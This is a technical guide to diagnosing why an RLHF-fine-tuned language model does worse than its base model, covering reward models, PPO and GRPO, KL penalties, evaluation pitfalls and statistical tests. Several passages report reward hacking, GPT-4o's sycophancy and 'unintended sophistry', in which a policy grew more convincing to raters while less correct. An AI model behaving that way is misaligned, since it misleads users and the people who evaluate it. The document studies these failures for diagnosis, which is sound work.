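# Diagnosing a fine-tuned model that underperforms its base model: is the reward model at fault?

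## How a model is fine-tuned against a reward model, and where it can go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model for qualities that people recognise easily but cannot write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or a suitable tone. People compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. OpenAI built InstructGPT this way in 2022, and ChatGPT made the method widely known. RLHF usually improves a model but sometimes makes it worse, and the engineer then has to find out whether the reward model, the training algorithm or something else caused the damage.

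### From the starting checkpoint to the reward model

The base model is the checkpoint, or saved set of weights, from which the fine-tuning run starts. Engineers have usually already trained it on prompts paired with good responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Much of the literature instead uses "base model" to mean a raw pretrained model, which has only learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. This difference matters when comparing published results.

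In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt an early OpenAI pipeline for summarising Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned pretrained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on 116,722 human-written summaries. They then trained reward models on 92,858 preference pairs, each containing a post, two summaries and a label for the one a human rater preferred. Finally, they had the language model generate a million summaries and trained it on the reward model's scores.

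A reward model is usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which ties the probability of a preference to a difference in scores:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

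Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the response that the rater chose, $y_r$ the one that the rater rejected, and $r_\phi$ the reward model with its weights $\phi$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A lead of one point for the chosen response corresponds to a 73% chance that a rater prefers it, and a lead of two points to 88%. Training minimises the average of the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big)$$

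over all pairs. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one point, so the reward model learns to put the chosen response ahead.

These formulas use only differences in score, so the training data cannot determine the absolute level of the scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A score of 3 therefore means nothing on its own, and a fair comparison of two language models has to use the same prompts for both.

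The true objective of fine-tuning is the quality that people want. Nobody can compute this directly, so training maximises a proxy reward, which is the reward model's score. Researchers who study the gap between the two often use a gold reward in place of true quality, typically the score of a larger or more trusted reward model.

### The penalised objective and the two common optimisers

In this setting the language model in training goes by the name of policy: for each prompt it defines a probability distribution over responses. Policy optimisation changes the weights $\theta$ of the policy $\pi_\theta$ to raise the penalised objective

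$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The first term is the average score of responses $y$ that the policy samples for prompts $x$ from the training set $D$. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which in most runs is a frozen copy of the base model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is zero when the two models are identical. At 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), a typical response from the policy is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. With $\beta = 0.05$,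 the value that Huang and colleagues used, a divergence of 10 nats subtracts half a point from the reward. The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, so a policy that drifts far from its starting point can get high scores for bad answers.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) pursues this objective in rounds. The policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. For each token PPO then estimates an advantage $A$, meaning how much better the outcome was than expected at that point. The expectation comes from a value model, a further network that learns to predict the eventual reward. Tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative one less. Since PPO often takes several gradient steps on the same batch, it tracks the ratio $\rho$ between a token's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the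 policy that sampled it, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token with a negative advantage once it has fallen by 20%. Clipping restrains the change only within one round, so the KL penalty is needed to restrain the total distance from the base model over thousands of rounds.

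Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in their DeepSeekMath paper, keeps the ratio and the clipping but does without the value model. The policy samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and the group's average serves as the expectation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

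Scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3 give advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and every token in a response receives the same advantage. If all the scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt produces no reward-driven update. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to intervene, notes that this happens when every response to a prompt makes the same mistake, which is when learning would be most valuable.

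Many current runs leave out the KL penalty. Lambert's RLHF Book, a textbook on the method, describes this as common in training for reasoning. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation*, the manual for a popular fine-tuning library, gives a default coefficient of zero, with no reference model in memory. Such a run maximises only the reward. To measure how far the policy moved, an engineer must compute the KL divergence separately, using a saved copy of the base model.

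The reward can also come from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs a test suite, or from a general-purpose language model that judges responses against written instructions. Most diagnostic checks still apply, because they need only a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. The exceptions are checks on the reward model's training, since a program has no preference data to inspect. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model, but it still has an implicit score, $\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Huang and colleagues extracted that score and found that it picked the preferred summary less often than an ordinary reward model did.

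### What "worse than the base model" can mean

People, or a language model that stands in for them, may prefer the base model's answers in side-by-side comparison. The fine-tuned model may score lower on a benchmark for the very task it trained on. Or it may have improved at that task and lost skills elsewhere, a side effect that the literature calls the alignment tax. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) puts a number on the lost skills. Let $C(\pi)$ be a model's average score on benchmarks unrelated to the preference training; the loss is then

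$$F(\pi_\theta) = C(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - C(\pi_\theta)$$

and a positive value means that the model has forgotten something. The paper measures agreement with human preferences separately, so one run can show a gain on that measure and a loss on the other.

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, as quoted in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), stated that RLHF lowered exam performance unless the developers worked to counteract it. This loss is not inevitable, since the same 2025 paper found that reasoning models recalled structured knowledge better than their base counterparts. Some of the measured loss may also be recoverable. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, cites work in which the model kept the knowledge and had only become worse at carrying out the task. A drop on an unrelated benchmark is therefore weak evidence against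 the reward model. It can occur even when the reward model ranked answers well and the optimiser worked correctly, if nothing in the objective protected the skill being tested.

Measures of quality can also move in opposite directions. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reproduces results from a 2024 study of "unintended sophistry", in which performance as perceived by human evaluators rose by 9.4 after RLHF, while an oracle reward based on the correct answers fell by 1.8. The policy had become better at convincing people, and an engineer who saw only the human ratings would have counted the run as a success.

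### Four places for the fault

A drop in performance may come from the evaluation, the reward, the policy optimisation, or the interaction between reward and optimisation.

Evaluation errors are common even in published work. In a 2025 post, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting models' scores in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning with official or standardised figures. Most of the papers gave scores that were far too low, and in quite a few cases the trained model was worse than the correctly evaluated starting model. They suggest causes including answer formats, faulty parsing of answers, sampling temperature and limits on output length, though these are partly guesses because the papers did not always give their settings. In those cases the errors hid a drop in performance, but an error in scoring the fine-tuned model, such as a parser that misses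 its new way of presenting an answer, would create an apparent drop where there is none.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a simple case of a faulty reward. A reward model had come to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The policy produced more and more apologies, its scores rose, and the training run collapsed. A reward can also go wrong even when each of its components is useful. OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, and the model became sycophantic. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on sycophancy*, was that this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

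Optimisation can fail even when the reward is good, and inspecting the reward will not then reveal the cause. Large training systems use one piece of software to generate responses and another to compute the updates, and small numerical differences make the two assign different probabilities to the same token. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolated the effect by building a generator that matched the training software exactly. The experimenters trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with each generator, keeping the reward and everything else the same. The score on held-out competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280 with the ordinary generator, but rose to 0.534 with the matched one.

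Problems in the interaction between PPO and the reward model are harder to diagnose. In two of the runs with 1-billion-parameter models that Huang and colleagues report, PPO raised the penalised objective, as intended, while the KL divergence grew to about 50 nats in one run and 85 in the other. At $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty for 85 nats is 4.25 points, and the extra reward more than offset it. Yet GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and some of them were strings of words run together without spaces. This is over-optimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. The reward models may also be at fault, since they agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of preference pairs. But the distance the policy moves matters too, because a reward model learns from responses written by people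 or earlier models, and no human comparison supports its scores for responses far from those. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses over-optimisation this way, as a shift in the data caused by the policy's own updates, and argues that even unlimited preference data may not cure it.

Fine-tuning can also go wrong without the policy exploiting the reward model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly, if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce. The same reward model may give clearly different scores to one base model's responses and nearly equal scores to another's, so neither the reward model nor the base model is defective on its own. This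 mismatch better explains a model that has failed to improve than one that has become worse than its base model.

### Why the final model's quality cannot settle the matter

Two fine-tuning runs can end with equally poor models for different reasons. A human evaluation of the final models can't distinguish these cases, but the change in average proxy reward during training can. If the reward rose while the answers got worse, the optimiser succeeded at raising a number that had stopped tracking quality, and the engineer should look at the reward and at how far the policy moved. If the reward fell along with quality, the reward model would have ranked the base model's answers higher, and the engineer should look at the training loop.

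Before the chatbot era, researchers often judged a learned reward function by training a policy on it and watching how the policy behaved. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) both object that after a failure it is often unclear whether the reward was wrong or the algorithm failed to learn a good policy from it. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) adds that this practice rejects good rewards whenever the optimiser fails. Training curves are of limited help, because a sudden collapse can come from badly chosen settings, a misspecified reward or numerical mismatch. To tell a faulty reward from failed optimisation, an engineer needs to compare the proxy reward of the base model's answers with that of the fine-tuned model's answers to the same prompts, which is the main comparison in the optimization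 verification test.

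## Confirming that the fine-tuned model is worse

Comparing proxy rewards makes sense only once the engineer knows that quality has fallen. An apparent drop can come from chance or from testing the two models differently, and ruling out both causes takes far less work than retraining a reward model.

### The same test for both models

The safest evaluation runs both models through one script and changes only the checkpoint. The script uses the same questions, prompt wording, sampling temperature, output length limit, answer-extraction code and chat template (the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply) for both. The base model needs a fresh run in this script because a score from a leaderboard or an old report may come from different settings.

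*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes several cases of evaluation errors. The book deals mainly with rewards computed by a program, but these errors would look the same with a learned reward model. In one case, a Qwen3 model looked broken after training because its reasoning used up the 512-token limit before it gave a final answer. The extraction code took a number from the reasoning instead. Verma raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, switched off reasoning mode and accepted only answers in the required box. The trained model then scored 90.5% and the base model 89.5%, a difference of two questions in 200.

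A length limit can also hurt one model more than the other. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) tested two models of 1.5 billion parameters on programming problems after reinforcement learning. With 8,000 tokens per answer, both beat their base model on the first attempt. With 2,000 tokens, both scored below it, and the limit cut off 50% of the base model's answers and between 61% and 82% of the trained models' answers. On mathematics problems, an 8,000-token limit made the training look better than it was, because it cut off 30.6% of the base model's answers but only 12.2% of one trained model's. The script should therefore report the share of cut-off answers next to each score, and the engineer should raise the limit until that share is small for both models.

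If the training and evaluation code wrap the prompt in different markers, the model sees prompts in an unfamiliar format during evaluation. Verma notes that malformed answers are then common in evaluation but absent in training. Printing the full prompt from both programs and comparing them character by character shows whether the templates match. A raw pretrained model is harder to evaluate fairly because it has never seen a chat template and may not stop when its answer is complete. One such model in Yang's tests failed to finish 78% of its answers. A low score of that kind is a poor measure of the model's ability, and it can hide damage from the fine-tuning.

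Answer extraction needs a similar check. A lenient parser that takes the last number gives credit for accidental matches, and a parser that compares strings marks 1/2 wrong when the key has 0.5. A strict parser may miss the fine-tuned model's new answer format, so it helps to count unreadable answers separately for each model. If they account for most of the accuracy gap, the fine-tuned model has changed its format and may have lost no ability.

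The choice of decoding mode can reverse a result. Verma tested a 14-billion-parameter model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, training raised the score from 10.0% to 26.7%. With the reasoning mode on, training lowered it from 45.8% to 22.2%, averaged over four seeds. Both measurements were correct, but the second is the relevant one for users who run the model with reasoning on, and an engineer who tested only greedy decoding would have missed the drop.

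Even careful evaluations of the same model can disagree. Verma measured one checkpoint of a search agent twice, with 500 questions per dataset each time, and got averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. This difference of almost eight points is larger than many of the drops that engineers try to explain. The book lists possible reasons, including a different data split, different extraction code and a changed search index, but does not determine the cause.

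### Is the difference larger than chance?

Suppose that the base model answers 62% of 500 questions correctly and the fine-tuned model 59%. Since both models answered the same questions, the engineer can sort the questions by who got them right:

| | Fine-tuned model right | Fine-tuned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model right** | 250 | 60 |
| **Base model wrong** | 45 | 145 |

The 395 questions on which the models agree carry no information about which is better. If the models were equally good, each of the other 105 would be as likely to favour one as the other. McNemar's test compares the imbalance with what coin flips would produce:

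$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}} = \frac{60 - 45}{\sqrt{105}} \approx 1.5$$

Here $b$ counts the questions that only the base model got right, and $c$ counts those that only the fine-tuned model got right. The difference is significant at the usual 5% level if $z$ exceeds 1.96. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 14% of the time, so this result is not enough to establish a drop. Nor does it establish that the models are equal, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of one point to a loss of seven.

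More questions would narrow that range. If the models kept disagreeing at the same rates, $z$ would reach 1.96 at about 900 questions, and an 80% chance of detecting the drop would require about 1,800. Sampling more answers to each question helps less than adding questions. In Yang's simulations of a related comparison, which kept the total number of answers the same, 4,000 problems with 128 answers each gave an 88% chance of detecting a real loss, and 1,000 problems with 512 answers each gave 49%.

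Small test sets are most misleading when an engineer uses them to choose between checkpoints. Verma first compared checkpoints on about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a score near 50% a 95% margin of error of 16 points either way. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on a set of trivia questions and 41.7% on a set of search queries. With 500 questions per dataset, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%, and some neighbouring checkpoints changed places in the ranking. An apparent drop between two checkpoints on a small test set may only mean that the first one scored high by chance.

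McNemar's test concerns two particular checkpoints. Whether the training recipe is harmful is a separate matter, because another run with a different random seed might end higher or lower. For a comparison of two recipes, Verma gives the standard formula for the number of runs that each one needs:

$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2 (z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

In this formula, $\Delta$ is the true difference to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the final score between seeds. $z_\alpha = 1.96$ and $z_\beta = 0.84$ correspond to the 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Verma's runs had a $\sigma$ of about 5 points, so detecting a difference of 5 points takes 16 runs per recipe, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes about 100. Few projects can do that many runs, and Verma withdrew an earlier finding based on a single seed. A base model is one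 fixed checkpoint and doesn't vary between seeds, so about half as many runs are enough to show that a recipe makes it worse. An engineer who only wants to know why one checkpoint is bad can skip the extra runs, but can't then conclude that the recipe is at fault.

### When people or a language model judge the answers

Open-ended answers have no answer key, so the usual score is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer. The same test applies, with wins and losses in place of $b$ and $c$ and ties left out. The test accounts only for random variation, and adding prompts does not correct a judge's bias.

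Human and model judges both tend to favour longer answers, and a confident tone or neat formatting can make them prefer an answer whose content is no better. Model judges may also favour the answer they read first, or text that resembles their own. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the longer answer on 80% of prompts, and a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. If the two models were equally good, the fine-tuned model would win 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56% of comparisons. A measured win rate of 52% would therefore mean that the fine-tuned model is worse, even though it wins more than half the time.

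Length bias often hides a drop in this way, because reward models can share the preference for length and teach the policy to write more. It can also create an apparent drop if fine-tuning has made answers shorter. A simple check is to recompute the win rate using only pairs of similar length. For model judges, the engineer should also present each pair in both orders and count a verdict that changes with the order as a tie. A judge that shares the reward model's biases will still approve of answers that exploit them. Where some prompts have checkable answers, the engineer can measure correctness, which style cannot influence. In the study of "unintended sophistry", human ratings rose while correctness fell.

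### Worse at the task it trained on

A confirmed drop on the trained task points most strongly to the reward, because the reward was supposed to measure that skill and the whole run was optimised to raise it. For Verma's search agent, the reward combined correctness with credit for how the agent searched. That reward stayed near 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. This pattern doesn't prove that the reward is at fault, because a failing optimiser can damage the same skill.

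It also helps to measure quality on the training prompts. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 20 passes through the data. After the fifth pass, its success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, while its score on held-out problems stayed at about 72%. The reward was based on a correct check of each answer throughout. When quality rises on the training prompts but stalls or falls on new ones, the model has overfit to the training prompts, and a better reward model would not help much.

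### Worse only at other skills

The alignment tax became a practical concern with InstructGPT. Its developers found that RLHF had lowered scores on public language benchmarks. As Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of the course that accompanies the RLHF Book, recounts, they responded by adding a term to the objective:

$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

This term rewards the policy for still assigning high probability to ordinary text from its pretraining data, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. The developers did not change the reward model. The reward had never measured the lost skills, so making the reward model better at ranking chat answers would not have protected them.

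More recent evidence suggests that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Lambert describes a visual navigation experiment in which researchers trained models with directions such as "north" and tested them with directions such as "left". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. This is probably because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses, so it strengthens things the model already does and tends to stay close to the base model.

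*RL's Razor*, another study that Lambert summarises, tested this account. Forgetting closely tracked the KL divergence between the base model and the trained model, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. Measuring that divergence takes only prompts from the new task, so an engineer can estimate the risk of forgetting before running any other benchmark. The engineer samples answers from the base model on the training prompts and averages $\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. This is the opposite direction from the KL penalty, which averages over the policy's answers.

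These results make the choice of checkpoints important. If supervised fine-tuning preceded reinforcement learning, comparing the final model with the original pretrained model measures the combined effect of both stages, and the supervised stage may have caused the decline. Testing many unrelated benchmarks also produces false alarms. With ten independent benchmarks and a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one spurious difference is about 40%, so the engineer should use a stricter threshold or repeat the test on fresh questions.

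A confirmed loss in untrained skills is evidence against the reward only if the reward directly encouraged the behavior that caused the loss. For example, if the model now fails at mathematics because it gives two-line answers, and the reward model scores short answers higher, then the reward is a plausible cause. Reading twenty or thirty of the new failures is usually enough to see whether they share such a trait.

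### Better on one attempt, worse over many

Some models improve on the first try and get worse when they can try many times. The measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For a question that the model solves with probability $p$ per attempt, it equals $1 - (1 - p)^k$. To estimate it, an engineer samples $n \geq k$ answers, counts the $c$ correct ones and computes

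$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

On a hypothetical test of two questions, the base model solves the first 50% of the time and the second 2% of the time, while the fine-tuned model solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per question, the fine-tuned model leads by an average score of 47.5% to 26%. With 100 attempts per question, the base model almost certainly solves the first at least once and has an 87% chance of solving the second, so it leads by 93% to 50%.

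In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Models trained with verifiable rewards did better with one attempt ($k = 1$), but their base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$. The researchers also read the base model's working on 25 grade-school problems it rarely solved and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses did not explain the results. They concluded that the training had made existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

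Later work confirmed part of this and weakened the general claim. Yang counted a crossover only if the trained model was significantly ahead at a small $k$ and significantly behind at a larger one. Of nine public checkpoints tested at ordinary length limits, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, one narrowly met this standard, and none did after correcting for multiple tests. Many of these tests had little power, so they don't show that crossovers are absent. With 1,060 new problems and a limit of about 32,000 tokens, two 1.5-billion-parameter models showed significant crossovers. They gained 8 and 11 points on the first attempt and lost about 2 points at $k = 128$. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no significant loss.

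Some runs improve the success rate at every $k$ tested. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GRPO raised a small Qwen3 model's success rate from 19.2% to 42.6% with one attempt and from 62.7% to 69.4% with 32. This result comes from a single training seed, and 32 attempts may be too few to show a reversal. In Yang's own training runs, GRPO fell behind the base model only at around 200 attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that the effect depends on the checkpoint's earlier training. Reinforcement learning straight from a pretraining checkpoint raised success with both 1 and 32 attempts, but after supervised fine-tuning on the same questions, it mainly raised success with one.

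The length of training matters too, though researchers disagree about how. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, training from the fifth to the twentieth pass over the training data raised single-attempt accuracy on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. They point out that a problem the model solves once in eight tries is already almost certain to be solved within 256. Further updates on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but they still make the model's answers less varied. When they updated only on problems with no correct answer among the eight tries, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues instead that early training narrows the range of problems a model can solve and that prolonged training can widen it. Measuring pass@k at several saved checkpoints shows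 whether a given run is narrowing or widening that range.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, explains mathematically how a correct reward can make a model worse at some problems. In Liu's mathematical model, each answer comes from a strategy, and all problems draw on the same set of strategies. Training shifts probability towards the strategies that succeed most often. If each strategy is the only way to solve certain problems, any gain in average accuracy must lower success on some problems. Liu proves this but did not test it on language models, for which the assumption may not hold. Yang's data fit the general idea. One base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one in 105 attempts and the other in none. About 2–3% of the problems that the base models could solve were never solved after training, usually because the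 trained model kept repeating one wrong answer.

A program checked the answers in all these experiments, so this pattern can appear even when the reward is correct, and it is not by itself a reason to suspect the reward model. The run was still a success if the model is used as a chatbot that gives one answer. But a system that samples hundreds of programs and keeps one that passes the tests will do worse with the fine-tuned model, and the first remedies to try are an earlier checkpoint and harder training problems.

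## Scoring both models' outputs with the reward model

Once the engineer has confirmed that the fine-tuned model does worse than the base model on the task it was trained on, the next step is to score both models' answers to the same prompts with the reward model. If the fine-tuned model's worse answers score higher, the reward model is the most likely cause of the drop. If the base model's better answers score higher, the reward model ranked the two models correctly, and the optimisation is the most likely cause. Scoring a few hundred answers takes far less compute than retraining the reward model or the fine-tuned model.

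### Ng's optimization verification test

Ng (2018), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a draft textbook on practical machine learning, calls this comparison the optimization verification test. Ng's first example is a speech recognition system that transcribes "I love machine learning" as "I love robots". A scoring function estimates the probability of a sentence given the audio, and a search algorithm looks for the sentence with the highest score. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are $50{,}000^N$ sentences of $N$ words, far too many to score, so the system uses beam search, which builds sentences step by step and keeps only a few top candidates. The mistake could have happened because the search dropped the correct sentence or because the scoring function gave "I love robots" a higher score.

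To find out which, the engineer scores the correct sentence $S^*$ and the actual output $S_{\text{out}}$:

- If $\text{Score}(S^*) > \text{Score}(S_{\text{out}})$, the scoring function ranked the sentences correctly and the search failed to find the better one. A wider beam might help.
- If $\text{Score}(S^*) \leq \text{Score}(S_{\text{out}})$, the scoring function is at fault. Even a perfect search would have had no reason to choose the correct sentence.

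One sentence is weak evidence, so Ng repeats the comparison for every error in a development set and counts how many come from the scoring function and how many from the search algorithm. If 95% come from the scoring function, a better search algorithm could remove only about 5% of the errors.

Ng's second example is closer to RLHF. A reinforcement learning algorithm learns to land a helicopter with its engine off. The reward function might give −1,000 for a crash and a positive number for a safe landing, depending on how smooth it was. Suppose the algorithm's landings are rougher than a human pilot's. If the pilot's landing earns the higher reward, the algorithm failed to maximise the reward. If the pilot's landing earns the same or less, the reward function doesn't capture what makes a landing good. The pilot only has to land better than the algorithm for this test to work.

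In the lecture slides *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Ng checks the simulator before comparing rewards. If the controller flies well in simulation but badly in the air, the simulator is wrong. The fine-tuning equivalent is a model that does well under training conditions but badly in the evaluation because the prompt template or the length limit differs.

### Using the base model as the better example

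In fine-tuning, the base model takes the pilot's place. The engineer proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a few hundred prompts, half from the training set and half from outside it, and sample an answer from each model with the training run's sampling settings.
2. Ask raters to compare the two answers without telling them which model wrote which.
3. Score the same answers with the exact reward from the training run, including any length penalty or other added term.
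4. Record the log-probability of each fine-tuned answer under both models, which gives the KL divergence.

The raters' judgements have to be new because the old preference data contains no answers from the fine-tuned model. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that over-optimisation is hard to detect without labelled examples from the region the policy is exploring. The judgements also have to be independent of the reward model. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) says that rewards and evaluations quickly become correlated when developers don't keep the parts of the system separate.

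The base model is a better comparison than an expert's answers. A small language model may be unable to write like an expert however well the optimiser works, so a higher score for the expert doesn't show that the optimiser failed. The model could certainly match the base model, because training started there. Making no updates would have kept the base model's reward with no KL penalty, so a run that ends below the base model on the training objective has done worse than no training.

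### Including the KL penalty

Comparing average rewards is enough when the run had no KL penalty. Otherwise the optimiser was maximising the penalised objective, and that is the number to compare. If the base model is also the reference model, its divergence is zero and its objective equals its average reward. Training has made progress on its own objective only if

$$\bar r_{\text{tuned}} - \bar r_{\text{base}} > \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{tuned}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

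where $\bar r$ is a model's average reward. Suppose the base model averages 1.0 and the fine-tuned model 1.4, with a divergence of 12 nats and $\beta = 0.05$. The penalty is 0.05 × 12 = 0.6, so the fine-tuned model's objective is 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8. Training lost 0.2 on the quantity it was supposed to maximise, although the raw reward rose by 0.4. To come out ahead, the fine-tuned model would have needed an average reward above 1.6.

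The loss also has a meaning in terms of distance. For a given prompt, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

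Putting this into the objective cancels the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives this identity, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. $Z(x)$ depends only on the reference model and the reward, so it is the same for both models and drops out of the comparison:

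$$J_{\text{base}} - J_{\text{tuned}} = \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{tuned}} \,\|\, \pi^*) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}} \,\|\, \pi^*)\big]$$

Here the divergences are averages over prompts. In the example, 0.2 / 0.05 = 4, so training left the model 4 nats further from the best policy than it was at the start. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) also compares training methods by reward minus the KL penalty, because this quantity rises exactly as the distance to the best policy falls.

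The engineer can apply the penalty to each answer, as *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) does, by subtracting $\beta$ times the log ratio of the two models' probabilities from the answer's reward. The engineer then averages the results over the fine-tuned model's own answers. The log ratio covers the whole answer, so it is a sum over tokens. Averaging over tokens would make the penalty hundreds of times too small for an answer of a few hundred tokens. If the reference model is a checkpoint other than the base model, the base model has a penalty too, and the engineer has to subtract it.

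A fall in the penalised objective means the training step needs attention, though the code may not have a bug. As *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, methods such as PPO and GRPO maximise substitutes that only approximate this objective. A correct implementation can also lower the objective if the learning rate is too high.

### Counting prompt by prompt

Averages don't show how often each kind of failure occurs. Suppose raters compare the two models' answers to 400 prompts, preferring the base model's on 200, the fine-tuned model's on 120 and neither on 80. The reward model scores the fine-tuned model's answer higher on 150 of the 200 prompts where raters preferred the base model's. By Ng's method, 75% of these failures come from the reward and 25% from the optimisation. The 95% confidence interval for the reward's share is 69% to 81%, so the engineer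 should work on the reward first.

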